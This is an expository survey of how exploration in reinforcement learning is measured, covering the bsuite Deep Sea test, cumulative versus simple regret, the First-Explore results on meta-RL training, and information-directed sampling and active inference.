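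Deep Sea rewards persistence rather than caution in the everyday sense: the agent has to keep accepting a small, known penalty for the chance of a much larger gain. It has no safe way to inspect the chest, so an agent that avoids every penalty never learns what the chest holds.

### Ten episodes against a hundred

Suppose an exploring agent loses 0.01 reward in every episode until it first reaches the goal reward in episode 30, and then repeats the same route. The actual loss is slightly smaller in failed episodes, because each includes at least one move to the left, which carries no penalty. A second agent always goes left, so its total reward is zero.

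| Episodes scored | Explorer's reward | Rival's reward | Explorer's regret | Rival's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 29 | −0.29 | 0 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| 100 | 70.0 | 0 | 29.0 | 99.0 |
| 10,000 | 9,871 | 0 | 29.0 | 9,900 |

The explorer scores worse on both measures if the evaluation stops at episode 29 or earlier, and better on both if it runs any longer. Reward and regret rank the agents the same way in every row, as they must in a single environment, so only the length of the evaluation changes the ranking. An evaluator who stopped after ten episodes would prefer the agent that never finds the reward, even though the explorer would find it twenty episodes later.

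The possibility of a bomb makes little difference. If the explorer reaches the chest in episode 30 and stays away after finding a bomb, its expected reward overtakes its rival's in episode 31 instead of episode 30. The bomb subtracts one point once, and the environment resets for the next episode.

### How bsuite scores the test

bsuite runs each agent on grids of size $N = 10, 12, \ldots, 50$, for 10,000 episodes each. A run counts as a success if the agent's average regret per episode drops below 0.9 sooner than the $2^N$ episodes that dithering would be expected to take. The score is the percentage of runs that succeed. (The paper's appendix words this differently. It gives sizes from 5 to 50, sets the threshold at 90 per cent of a random agent's regret and does not mention $2^N$. A random agent's average regret is close to 0.995 on all but the smallest grids, so the two thresholds nearly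 coincide.)

The explorer in the example passes in episode 33, when its average regret is $29/33 \approx 0.88$. Its rival never passes because its average regret stays at 0.99. Since the best possible average reward is 0.99, an average regret below 0.9 is equivalent to an average reward above 0.09.

The evaluator's choice of threshold determines how much an agent may explore before it counts as a failure. This matters much more than the choice between reward and regret, and bsuite's threshold is lenient. On a grid of size 14 or above, an agent that first reaches the reward in episode 9,000, and reaches it in every episode after that, ends with an average regret of 0.8999. It passes, as does the agent that took 30 episodes, even though the first collects a total reward of 901 and the second 9,871. A threshold of 0.5 would fail any agent that first succeeded after episode 5,000, and a threshold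 of 0.001 would fail even the agent that took 30.

On the smallest grids, the $2^N$ condition is stricter than the limit of 10,000 episodes, which alone would give random action plenty of time to reach the reward when $N = 10$. An agent that presses buttons at random until it first succeeds, then repeats the winning route, would still pass about 60 per cent of runs at sizes 10 and 12 and 42 per cent at size 14, but fewer than 1 per cent at size 20. Its expected score averaged over all the sizes would be below 10 per cent, so a high score requires something better than chance.

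### What agents scored

The published results are now mainly of historical interest. Osband, Doron and colleagues compared three agents: A2C, which adjusts its policy directly; DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action; and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several such networks on different samples of its experience and uses one of them to choose the actions for a whole episode. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time grew steadily rather than explosively with the size of the grid. Osband and others had designed Bootstrapped DQN for this kind of problem, so the result mostly confirms that the test detects what it was meant to.

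On bsuite's other tests, Bootstrapped DQN performed much like DQN, so an overall average would have hidden most of its advantage on Deep Sea. With fewer than ten networks, the agent could not solve the large Deep Sea grids, but larger ensembles solved them reliably. Going from 10 networks to 30 made little difference across the suite.

Colosseum, a later software package, includes Deep Sea among its environments. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, used it to evaluate an agent with two policies that learn from the same stored experience. One policy explores situations where the agent's value estimates are uncertain, and the other maximises reward. An evaluator of such an agent has to decide which policy to score. Cumulative regret over all episodes includes the reward lost by the exploring policy, whereas testing only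 the reward-maximising policy at the end gives something close to simple regret.

A 2023 article in ICLR Blogposts found the same problem with ordinary DQN. It used a reduced version of bsuite and varied how long the agent took to phase out random actions. The agent did best when this took the first tenth of training, and longer periods lowered its score. The article acknowledges that longer exploration might have compared better if bsuite had separated training from testing, since most of its scores count regret while the agent is still learning.

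Comparisons between old and new scores also need care. According to a note in the code repository for DeepMind's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, a later change to the software will affect agents' scores.

### When the losses occur

Cumulative regret adds up an agent's losses without recording when they happened. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 bad steps in a million and lose one point on each. One agent's bad steps occur singly throughout the period, while the other's occur in a row near the end. Both have a regret of 1,000, but anyone who relied on the second agent during that run would have had much worse service.

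Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure that tells such agents apart. It applies to algorithms that run without restarts, follow one policy for a while and then compute a new one. An *exploration time* is a moment when the algorithm gives up a policy that is optimal from its current position for one that may lead to a suboptimal action. Let $\tau_i$ be the $i$-th exploration time, and let $\mathrm{Reg}(a, b)$ be the expected regret between steps $a$ and $b$. The *regret of exploration* over a window of $T$ steps is

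$$\mathrm{RegExp}(T) = \limsup_{i \to \infty} \mathrm{Reg}(\tau_i, \tau_i + T)$$

This is the most the agent can expect to lose in the $T$ steps after it starts exploring, once it has been learning for a very long time. The limit excludes mistakes the agent makes early in learning.

The measure revealed a weakness in a large family of optimistic algorithms. Many of them recompute their policy only when the number of times they have tried some action in some state has doubled. An algorithm that has already tried a bad action 1,000 times and returns to it may therefore take it another 1,000 times before recomputing its policy, and 2,000 times on the next occasion. Total regret can stay low because these periods of poor play become rarer, but each one lasts longer. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show this pattern in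 a single run of one such algorithm. They also prove that under this doubling rule the regret of exploration grows in proportion to $T$, the worst possible rate, for a broad class of environments.

Their first remedy, in 2023, was to drop a policy as soon as it no longer looked nearly as good as the best alternative. This made the regret of exploration logarithmic in $T$, but it required constant, heavy computation, and their proof covered only environments where actions have no random effects on the state. The 2025 paper replaces doubling with a rule that requires an ever smaller percentage increase in visits. The new rule achieves logarithmic regret of exploration in two wider classes of environments and leaves the guarantees on total regret mostly intact, so an evaluator who looked only at those guarantees would see little reason to prefer it.

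The same difference appears in bandits. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) proves that Thompson sampling has the lowest possible regret of exploration, equal to the reward lost by pulling the worse arm once. UCB instead tends to pull the worse arm several times in a row whenever it returns to it. In a clinical trial, several consecutive patients would receive the worse treatment long after the evidence had begun to favour the other one.

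The regret of exploration appeals to an evaluator who cares about caution because it favours brief checks over long commitments to a doubtful option. But it is defined only if the agent keeps exploring forever. In Deep Sea, an agent that knows the rewards are fixed has nothing left to explore once it has found the treasure, so the measure is undefined.

### Knowing what is in the chest

Deep Sea's designers can calculate regret only because they placed the treasure and so know the best possible reward. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, a human can spot the best policy almost instantly, but that human would be looking at a picture of the grid, which the agent never sees.

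An evaluator must know what the chest holds to calculate regret. An agent that goes left for 10,000 episodes has the same record, with a total reward of 0, whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb. Its regret is 9,900 if the chest holds treasure, but 0 if it holds a bomb, because going left was then the best choice. In an unfamiliar environment, the evaluator usually doesn't know the best achievable reward and so can't calculate the agent's regret.

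Because Deep Sea is a simple grid, a programmer could also get a perfect score without making the agent any better at exploring, by building in the rule "go right wherever you know how, and guess elsewhere". This rule is the fastest way to learn Deep Sea, but Osband and colleagues point out that it does not carry over to other problems. The bsuite paper presents its tests as diagnostic tools and calls the summary score "quick and dirty". It recommends also looking at how learning time grows with grid size, which shows where an agent starts to fail.

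## First-Explore: what training on cumulative reward does to exploration

A programmer can write down the best way to explore Deep Sea, but few tasks are that simple, so researchers would like agents to learn how to explore. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, they try to achieve this by training one agent on many related environments, such as thousands of different mazes. The agent plays several episodes in each maze and remembers the earlier ones, while training gradually adjusts its neural network to make better use of those memories. After training, the network stays fixed, and the agent adapts to an unfamiliar maze through memory alone.

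*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to score a meta-reinforcement learning agent. One adds up its reward over the first $k$ episodes in a new environment, so any reward lost by exploring lowers the score. The other lets the agent explore for $k$ episodes and scores only the next one, a measure close to simple regret. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) argue that training on cumulative reward can teach an agent not to explore, even when exploring would have increased that reward.

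### How training removes exploration

The simplest example in the First-Explore paper is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The mean rewards of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical one is worse than the first arm, but the best of the nine has a mean reward of about 1.5 on average. A good agent tries the other arms and then sticks with the best.

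An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it pulls an arm that gives a reward of 1.5, it doesn't go back, because it has not yet learned to use its memory. Pulling an unknown arm therefore lowers its reward by 0.5 on average and brings no later benefit. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, so the agent pulls the first arm more and more often. It then has fewer chances to learn to return to a good arm, and eventually it stops trying the others. Further training doesn't help, because the agent no longer discovers anything it could exploit.

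This happens only if exploring lowers immediate reward and increases later reward only when the agent reliably exploits what it finds. Norman and Clune tested three established methods that train a single policy on cumulative reward. RL² gives the agent a recurrent neural network as its memory and trains it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. VariBAD also trains the agent to infer which environment it is probably in and to act on that belief. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states, which shrinks to zero during training.

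### Two policies, combined after training

First-Explore, an alternative to training on cumulative reward, trains two policies. The explore policy produces a record of its exploration, and the exploit policy uses that record to try to earn as much as possible in one episode. During training, an exploiting episode follows each exploring one. If the exploiting episode earns at least as much as the best one so far, training makes its actions more likely. If it earns strictly more, training also reinforces the preceding exploring episode. The explore policy isn't trained on its own reward, so low reward early in training doesn't teach it to stop exploring.

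After training, First-Explore tries different values of $k$ on new environments, exploring for the first $k$ episodes and exploiting for the rest. It keeps the $k$ with the highest average cumulative reward.

### Results in three domains

| Mean cumulative reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
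| Treasure rooms, values −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, values 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the bandit where the first arm gives a reward of 0.5, four of five RL² training runs produced an agent that pulled only that arm and scored 50. UCB-1 and Thompson sampling, which need no training, scored 116.8 and 123.3. When the first arm gives 0, the same as the average of the others, exploring doesn't reduce expected reward at first, and RL² does slightly better than UCB-1. Raising one arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the total reward available, yet it cut RL²'s score by more than half. This is the clearest evidence for Norman and Clune's explanation. They left VariBAD and HyperX out of this test because both did badly even when exploring required no early loss of reward, so the bandit results don't show what held those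 two back.

Dark Treasure Rooms are 9-by-9 grids with eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates and plays ten episodes of nine steps. In the harder version, each object's value is drawn uniformly between −4 and 2, so the first visit to an object yields −1 on average. A third of the objects have positive values, which average 1. Returning only to these objects therefore yields an average of 1/3 per later episode for each object found, so exploring increases total reward only if the agent does this in more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD learned to barely move. First-Explore explored for two episodes and then exploited. Its total reward of 2.0 exceeded 1.78, the most an agent could get by exploring perfectly for one episode and then exploiting perfectly.

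The other methods also did poorly when exploring sacrificed less reward. With values from about −2.8 to 2, exploring increases total reward if the agent can exploit a discovery in more than one later episode. First-Explore scored 4.4 with these values, and none of the others scored above 0.8. Longer training did not help HyperX in the harder version, where it ended up near zero even after ten times the usual amount.

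In Ray Maze, the agent finds its way through a random maze using 15 distance readings. It can see three goals, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1. Only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts, and there are four episodes. The expected reward for a first visit is −0.4, but each remaining episode adds 0.3, because the agent can return if the goal was good. Trying a goal in the first episode is therefore worth $-0.4 + 3 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. If that goal is bad, trying another in the second episode is worth 0.2. The best possible expected total is $0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, and First-Explore reached 0.47. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which gives a total reward of 0. Norman and Clune did not test a version of this maze without a penalty for exploring, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of navigating it.

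### A poor training signal can still be a good final score

Norman and Clune also evaluate First-Explore by cumulative reward, and it scores highest in every row of the table. Their results are therefore evidence against training on cumulative reward but not against using it to evaluate trained agents, since ranking these agents by total reward would have selected the one that explores.

Cumulative regret necessarily ranks the agents the same way as cumulative reward. In the bandit where the first arm yields 0.5, an agent that knew every arm's mean would collect a total reward of about 149, so First-Explore's regret is about 21 and RL²'s is about 93. Training RL² on regret instead of reward would make no difference. The signal that trains the explore policy would be a poor final score, because an agent that only explored would never use what it learned.

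### Why training can miss the best policy

As Murphy observed, the policy that maximizes expected cumulative reward explores by the right amount. In Ray Maze, that policy earns 0.64. With two episodes instead of four, trying a goal would lose 0.1 on average, so spinning on the spot would be the right choice. When training fails to find the best policy, the learning algorithm is partly at fault, but the objective also matters because the algorithm improves a policy in small steps and the objective determines which steps count as improvements.

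A treasure room with a single object shows how this goes wrong. Let $e$ be the probability that the agent visits the object in the first of ten episodes, and $q$ the probability that it returns to a good object in each later episode. The expected total is

$$V(e,q) = e\left(-1 + 9 \cdot \frac{q}{3}\right) = e(3q - 1)$$

The best policy has $e = q = 1$ and earns a total reward of 2. But while $q$ is below 1/3, exploring more lowers the total, so training reduces $e$. The benefit of improving $q$ is proportional to $e$, so the incentive to exploit better shrinks as $e$ falls. Once $e$ reaches 0, that incentive is gone and $e$ stays at 0.

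Whether this happens depends on how quickly the agent learns each skill. Suppose it starts with $e = 1$ and $q = 0$, and training follows the slope of $V$. If both probabilities adjust at the same rate, $q$ passes 1/3 before the agent stops exploring, and the agent reaches the best policy. If $q$ adjusts less than a ninth as fast as $e$, the agent stops exploring first. The second case is plausible in practice because standing still is easier to learn than returning to a remembered place.

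Norman and Clune overstate the problem's novelty when they call it "previously unrecognized". *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had already described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which an agent must explore well to learn to exploit and vice versa, and had warned that training could get stuck as a result. Norman and Clune add a demonstration that training can actively teach an agent to avoid exploring when exploring immediately lowers its reward. The earlier paper's method, DREAM, removes the circular dependence by giving the learner a label for each environment during training. Stanford AI Lab explains that DREAM's agent is scored only on episodes after the first. Norman and Clune object that DREAM can't handle previously unseen environments during training.

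### Evidence that reward alone can teach exploration

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a transformer only to maximise reward, and it learned to explore when environments recurred and its memory was long enough. On a scale where random action scores 0 and an oracle scores 1, it scored 0.70 on three-armed bandits that stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the bandit changed after every episode, the transformer scored close to 0.

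But all their training data came from uniformly random actions, so the data contained plenty of exploration no matter what the agent learned to prefer. Their environments also had no safe reward that the agent had to give up before it knew anything. Their result shows that reward can teach exploration when the data already contain it, which is compatible with Norman and Clune's finding.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a more serious counterexample, because its agent generated its own training data. The agent was a language model trained on its discounted total reward over up to three attempts at a task. In Minesweeper, it succeeded on the first attempt 44.1 per cent of the time, against 52.0 per cent for the best model trained on single attempts. But within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent.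 Training on the total did not suppress exploration here, perhaps because a pretrained language model can already make some use of notes on its earlier attempts. An untrained network can't, and Norman and Clune's problem starts from that inability.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that training language models on bandits lowered regret but made the models more likely to give up on the best arm. Training on the bandit's own rewards raised average reward over 300 pulls from 0.79 to 1.01, but in three of 64 test runs the trained model never pulled the best arm in the second half. This never happened with the original model. A version trained to imitate UCB had the highest average reward, 1.05, but stopped pulling the best arm in this way in six runs. These counts are small, but they suggest that average regret can improve while exploration gets less reliable.

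Chen and colleagues also tried a training reward based on regret, which scores each pull from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best. They expected it to reduce noise without changing the optimal policy. The optimal policy does stay the same for a single bandit, but the rescaling weights bandits differently, so it can change which policy is best across many. The model trained this way gave up on the best arm in four runs.

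### Other training objectives

Some researchers stop rewarding the early episodes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that training on summed reward can collapse into greedy behaviour, and points to E-RL², a variant of RL² that counts only the last episode's reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes an option to ignore reward from exploration episodes. Norman and Clune object that E-RL² fixes the number of exploration episodes before training and leaves the agent to work out which of them helped.

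Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each episode for its improvement on the one before. Over three episodes, these differences add up to the reward of the last:

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

In training, though, Yang and colleagues discount later episodes by a factor of 0.6, so the terms don't fully cancel and the first episode's reward keeps a weight of 0.4. Their agent's success rate in the puzzle game Sokoban rose from 40.6 per cent at first to 77.3 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for Jiang and colleagues' method. On a shopping task, they report 100 per cent for their agent and 70.3 per cent for Jiang and colleagues' method, but Jiang and colleagues reported 89.1 per cent within three attempts. Yang and colleagues recommend judging their agent from the third episode on, since they did not train it to do well before then. An evaluator who added up all three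 episodes might rank it lower.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on the best result it can expect from several tries. The agent then benefits from varying its attempts, even without an exploration bonus, because a bad attempt doesn't lower the score if another goes well. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) is closer to First-Explore. It trains a policy to identify the best arm, then has the agent pull that arm for the rest of the episode to keep regret low.

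Information gain has the same weakness whether it is used as a training reward or as a score. Norman and Clune warn that an agent may spend its episodes learning, for example, the exact penalty for an action it should avoid anyway.

First-Explore creates a safety problem because its explore policy is not trained to avoid negative rewards. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people in the kitchen while trying a new recipe, even though its rewards penalise this. Choosing $k$ by cumulative reward takes such penalties into account, but it can only shorten the exploration, not make it more careful. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training. Like training on cumulative reward, this would discourage some kinds of exploration, but it would do so deliberately.

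## The revealing action: measuring how much an agent's uncertainty falls

First-Explore judges an exploratory episode by the reward the agent earns afterwards. An evaluator can also judge exploration directly, by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. Information theory provides a unit for measuring that reduction, but the evaluator must still decide which uncertainty matters and how much reward an agent should give up to reduce it.

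### Entropy, beliefs and mutual information

An agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possibilities it cannot yet tell apart. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every possibility by how likely that possibility made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The updated distribution is the *posterior belief*. Its *entropy* measures how uncertain it is:

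$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A hundred equally likely possibilities have an entropy of $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. If the agent assigns a probability of 90 per cent to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, the entropy is 1.13 bits.

The *mutual information* between an observation and an unknown is how much the observation is expected to reduce the unknown's entropy. An action's information gain is therefore the mutual information between its outcome and a target, the unknown chosen by the evaluator. The target could be the identity of the best action or every detail of the environment. Some curious agents seek out observations they can't predict, which makes the next observation the target.

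### One pull that identifies the best of 100 arms

In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) describe a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Suppose there are 100 arms, each equally likely to be the good one. The agent can also take a *revealing action*, which gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good arm. This reward is never above 0.5, so the agent knows from the start that the revealing action is not the best one. But the reward identifies the good arm at once. For example, a reward of 0.0125 means that arm 40 is the good one.

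Pulling an ordinary arm reveals much less. One time in a hundred it succeeds and removes all 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise it rules out a single arm, which removes only 0.0145 bits. The average gain is

$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

so the revealing action yields about 82 times as much information.

Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, so it never takes the revealing action. Instead, it tries the arms one after another and fails 49.5 times on average. UCB has the same problem because it also considers only actions that might be best.

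| Steps | Reward, revealing action first | Reward, Thompson sampling | Bits gained, revealing action first | Bits gained, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 0.55 | 6.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 99.03 | 50.50 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

At every horizon, the agent that takes the revealing action has the higher cumulative reward. After 100 steps, total information gain doesn't distinguish the agents, although one has earned almost twice as much reward as the other. An evaluator who scores information therefore also has to record when the agent gained it, or how much reward the agent gave up to get it.

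The example tests curiosity less than it seems to. The revealing action gives an average reward of 0.026, more than the 0.01 expected from a guess, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would also take it. If the revealing action gave a thousandth as much, taking it instead of guessing would reduce the expected immediate reward by about 0.01 but still avoid more than 48 failures.

Russo and Van Roy call this example somewhat contrived and follow it with one closer to practical problems. One of 128 ingredients works, and the agent can test mixtures. The reward is the working ingredient's share of the mixture. Thompson sampling tests one ingredient at a time and fails 63.5 times on average before finding the one that works. An agent that mixes half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in seven tests, with a total regret of about 6. Mixing doesn't reduce the expected reward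 of a test, because the higher chance of including the working ingredient offsets its smaller share.

### How much reward a bit may cost

Russo and Van Roy combine regret and information in the *information ratio*. Let $\Delta_t$ be the agent's expected regret at step $t$, and $g_t$ its expected information gain about which action is best. Then

$$\Psi_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}$$

This ratio is $0.974^2/6.64 = 0.14$ for the revealing action and $0.99^2/0.081 = 12.1$ for an ordinary arm. At every step, their method, *information-directed sampling*, chooses the action, or the random mixture of two actions, with the lowest ratio.

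A low ratio guarantees low regret. By definition, the regret at each step is $\Delta_t = \sqrt{\Psi_t}\sqrt{g_t}$. Adding up the steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \leq \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t}$$

The gains $g_t$ cannot add up to more than $H$, the agent's initial uncertainty about the best action, because the agent can't lose more uncertainty than it had. If $\bar\Psi$ is the average ratio, then after taking expectations

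$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \leq \sqrt{\bar\Psi\, H\, T}$$

The bound holds for any policy. In the 100-arm example, it is 0.97 for an agent that starts with the revealing action, which equals that agent's regret. For Thompson sampling, the bound is about 54 and the actual regret is 49.5.

The bound allows more regret per bit when a step yields less information. If the ratio is at most 1, a step that yields one bit may incur up to 1 point of regret, while a step that yields a hundredth of a bit may incur up to 0.1 points, or 10 points per bit. Small amounts of information are allowed more regret per bit because they are harder to get. Suppose a familiar arm succeeds half the time and an unfamiliar one succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, with equal probability. Trying the unfamiliar arm incurs 0.05 points of expected regret and yields 0.029 bits, which is 1.7 points per bit. If its success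 rate is instead 51 or 49 per cent, trying it incurs 0.005 points and yields 0.00029 bits, or 17 points per bit. The information ratio is about 0.09 in both cases. An evaluator who allowed at most 5 points per bit would penalise an agent for exploring only in the second case, even though each trial there incurs a tenth as much regret.

The ratio also reflects how much one action reveals about others. Russo and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling keeps the ratio at or below half the number of actions, provided rewards vary by at most 1 and information is measured in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If every observation shows what all the actions would have earned, the limit is 1/2 regardless of the number of actions.

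In simulations with ten unrelated arms and 1,000 steps, information-directed sampling had an average regret of 18.0, against 28.1 for Thompson sampling. With normally distributed rewards, a variant of it averaged 58.4 and Thompson sampling 69.1. But the variant did worse in its bad runs. Its regret exceeded 158 in 5 per cent of runs, while the corresponding figure for Thompson sampling was 127. The method also looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't help in problems like Deep Sea, where early moves reveal nothing by themselves.

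Counting bits has an advantage over asking whether the next observation would change the agent's decision, because it also credits observations that would change the decision only in combination. Suppose a familiar arm succeeds half the time. An unfamiliar arm succeeds either 75 per cent or 25 per cent of the time, and the higher rate has a probability of 20 per cent. One success raises the probability that the unfamiliar arm is better to only 43 per cent, so the agent would still choose the familiar one, but two successes in a row would change its decision. A rule called the *knowledge gradient*, which values an observation by its immediate effect on the decision, gives the first trial no value and so never tries the unfamiliar arm. Information-directed sampling always gives that arm some chance of being tried, because the first trial yields 0.12 bits.

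An agent may also get information without acting on the environment. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) study agents that can query an outside source and so avoid the regret they would incur by learning through trial and error. They prove upper and lower bounds on Bayesian regret in terms of the information an agent has accumulated, and apply them to question answering with language models. A score that penalized such an agent for queries but ignored the failures they prevented would count the drawbacks of querying without its benefits.

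### Choosing the target

The revealing action would score 6.64 bits whether the target were the best arm or the whole environment, because knowing the good arm means knowing the whole environment. In most problems, the two targets give different scores. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks her favourite from those on display, and the reward is 1 for her overall favourite, 1/2 for her second choice, 1/3 for her third, and so on. Showing every product is the best action whatever her preferences, so the agent has no uncertainty about the best action and nothing useful to learn.

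With ten products, however, the customer's full ranking has 21.8 bits of uncertainty, and showing everything removes only 3.3 of them by revealing her favourite. An agent that values information about the environment highly enough will then hide her favourite to find out her second choice, hide that too, and continue until it knows the ranking. This takes nine displays and incurs 6.2 points of regret. An evaluator who scored agents by information about the environment would rank the one that hid the customer's favourite products well above the others.

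Information about the best action can also be a poor target when the leading options are almost equally good. Learning which is better may yield a full bit of information but hardly any extra reward. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore seek information about the difference in total reward between policies that might be optimal. Their method picks the two candidate policies whose difference is most uncertain, then asks a human expert the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. In one example, a robot collecting food doesn't know how much a person likes each of four items. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. An agent trying to learn every preference would ask about all four.

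The *noisy television* problem arises when an agent seeks observations it can't predict. In a maze with a television that shows random pictures, such an agent may stop and watch forever because it can never predict the next picture. Suppose the television shows one of 16 pictures each time, with equal probability, and the agent starts without knowing how often each appears.

| Target | First look | After 1,000 looks |
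|---|---|---|
| The next picture | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| How often each picture appears | 0.57 bits | 0.01 bits |
| The best route through the maze | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy of the next picture comes partly from what the agent has yet to learn and partly from chance, and learning reduces only the first part. An agent that seeks information about the environment therefore eventually stops watching a television that shows only noise. But if the television showed a long documentary, that agent might watch to the end because there would be plenty to learn. Choosing the best route as the target avoids both distractions, provided the agent knows that the television has no bearing on the route. However, that target requires a task, because an agent that doesn't yet know what it will have to do can't tell which facts are irrelevant.

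### When seeking information costs too much reward

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience that treats action and learning as parts of a single process. Its agents choose actions by *expected free energy*, which combines the expected reward with the information they expect to gain. A number called the *precision* sets the relative weight of the two. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) uses small environments with a finite number of states to compare these agents with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value to allow for error in the estimate.

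One part of expected free energy has the noisy television problem. It rewards the agent for reaching states it could not predict, and this reward doesn't fade when the transitions are random. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that it can make regret grow linearly with the number of episodes, even for an agent that already knows the environment perfectly. They also construct a case where an agent rewarded for learning what each hidden state looks like chooses an inferior action because it leads to many distinct observations. If there are more than twice as many of these observations as episodes, the agent doesn't run out of new ones.

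Removing these distractions isn't enough, because information gain shrinks too fast. After $N$ tries of an action, one more try provides information about its effects roughly proportional to $1/N$, while the typical error in its estimated value is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose an unfamiliar arm succeeds 52 per cent of the time and a familiar one 50 per cent. After 100 tries, slightly bad luck could put the estimate for the better arm at 47 per cent. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ would keep the agent trying it, but with a bonus of $1/100 = 0.01$ the agent switches to the familiar arm and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. It then loses 0.02 per step for as long as it runs. Multiplying the bonus by ten only postpones the problem, since $10/N$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt{N}$ once $N$ passes 100.

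Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen in an environment with only four states. For any fixed exchange rate, the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of taking the best action only a bounded number of times, however long it runs, so its expected regret grows linearly. Standard active-inference agents also have linear regret, because they choose partly at random and so never stop taking inferior actions at some minimum rate.

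The remedy is to take the square root of the information gain, then scale it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the information ratio, which squares regret before comparing it with information. The calibrated agent's regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) reaches a similar result by adjusting the exchange rate during learning. Its agent adds $\sigma^2/2\tau$ to an expected reward with uncertainty $\sigma$, and tunes $\tau$ to minimise a bound on regret. In a one-step problem, the best $\tau$ is proportional to $\sigma$, so the bonus is proportional to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$.

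Even after calibration, information gain has no proven advantage when the reward stays fixed. The calibrated agent's regret bound is larger than that of Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states. This is because the calibrated agent guards against errors in its whole model of what an action does, while Bayes-UCBVI guards only against errors that affect the current reward. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that the calibrated agent would do worse in a typical environment.

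That extra protection is useful if someone chooses the rewards after looking at the agent's data. A model that is accurate for any one reward chosen in advance will still have errors somewhere, and an adversary who sees the data can choose a reward that depends on those errors. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that Bayes-UCBVI's regret then grows almost linearly, while the calibrated agent's still grows as a square root. The same could happen without an adversary if an agent sets its own goals from its experience. But the advantage isn't specific to information gain, because older methods that keep a margin of error around the whole model have the same protection. The advantage also disappears if the goals vary but were fixed before the agent started.

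According to the paper, a preprint from October 2026, AI agents found the counterexamples behind its lower bounds, so these proofs in particular need independent checking. The contrast between $1/N$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$ is better supported because it follows from standard statistics.

### From an agent's objective to an evaluator's score

These theorems concern agents that choose actions to gain information. They don't show that an evaluator who measures information will rank agents badly, because measuring it doesn't change what the agents do unless someone trains or selects them on the measurement.

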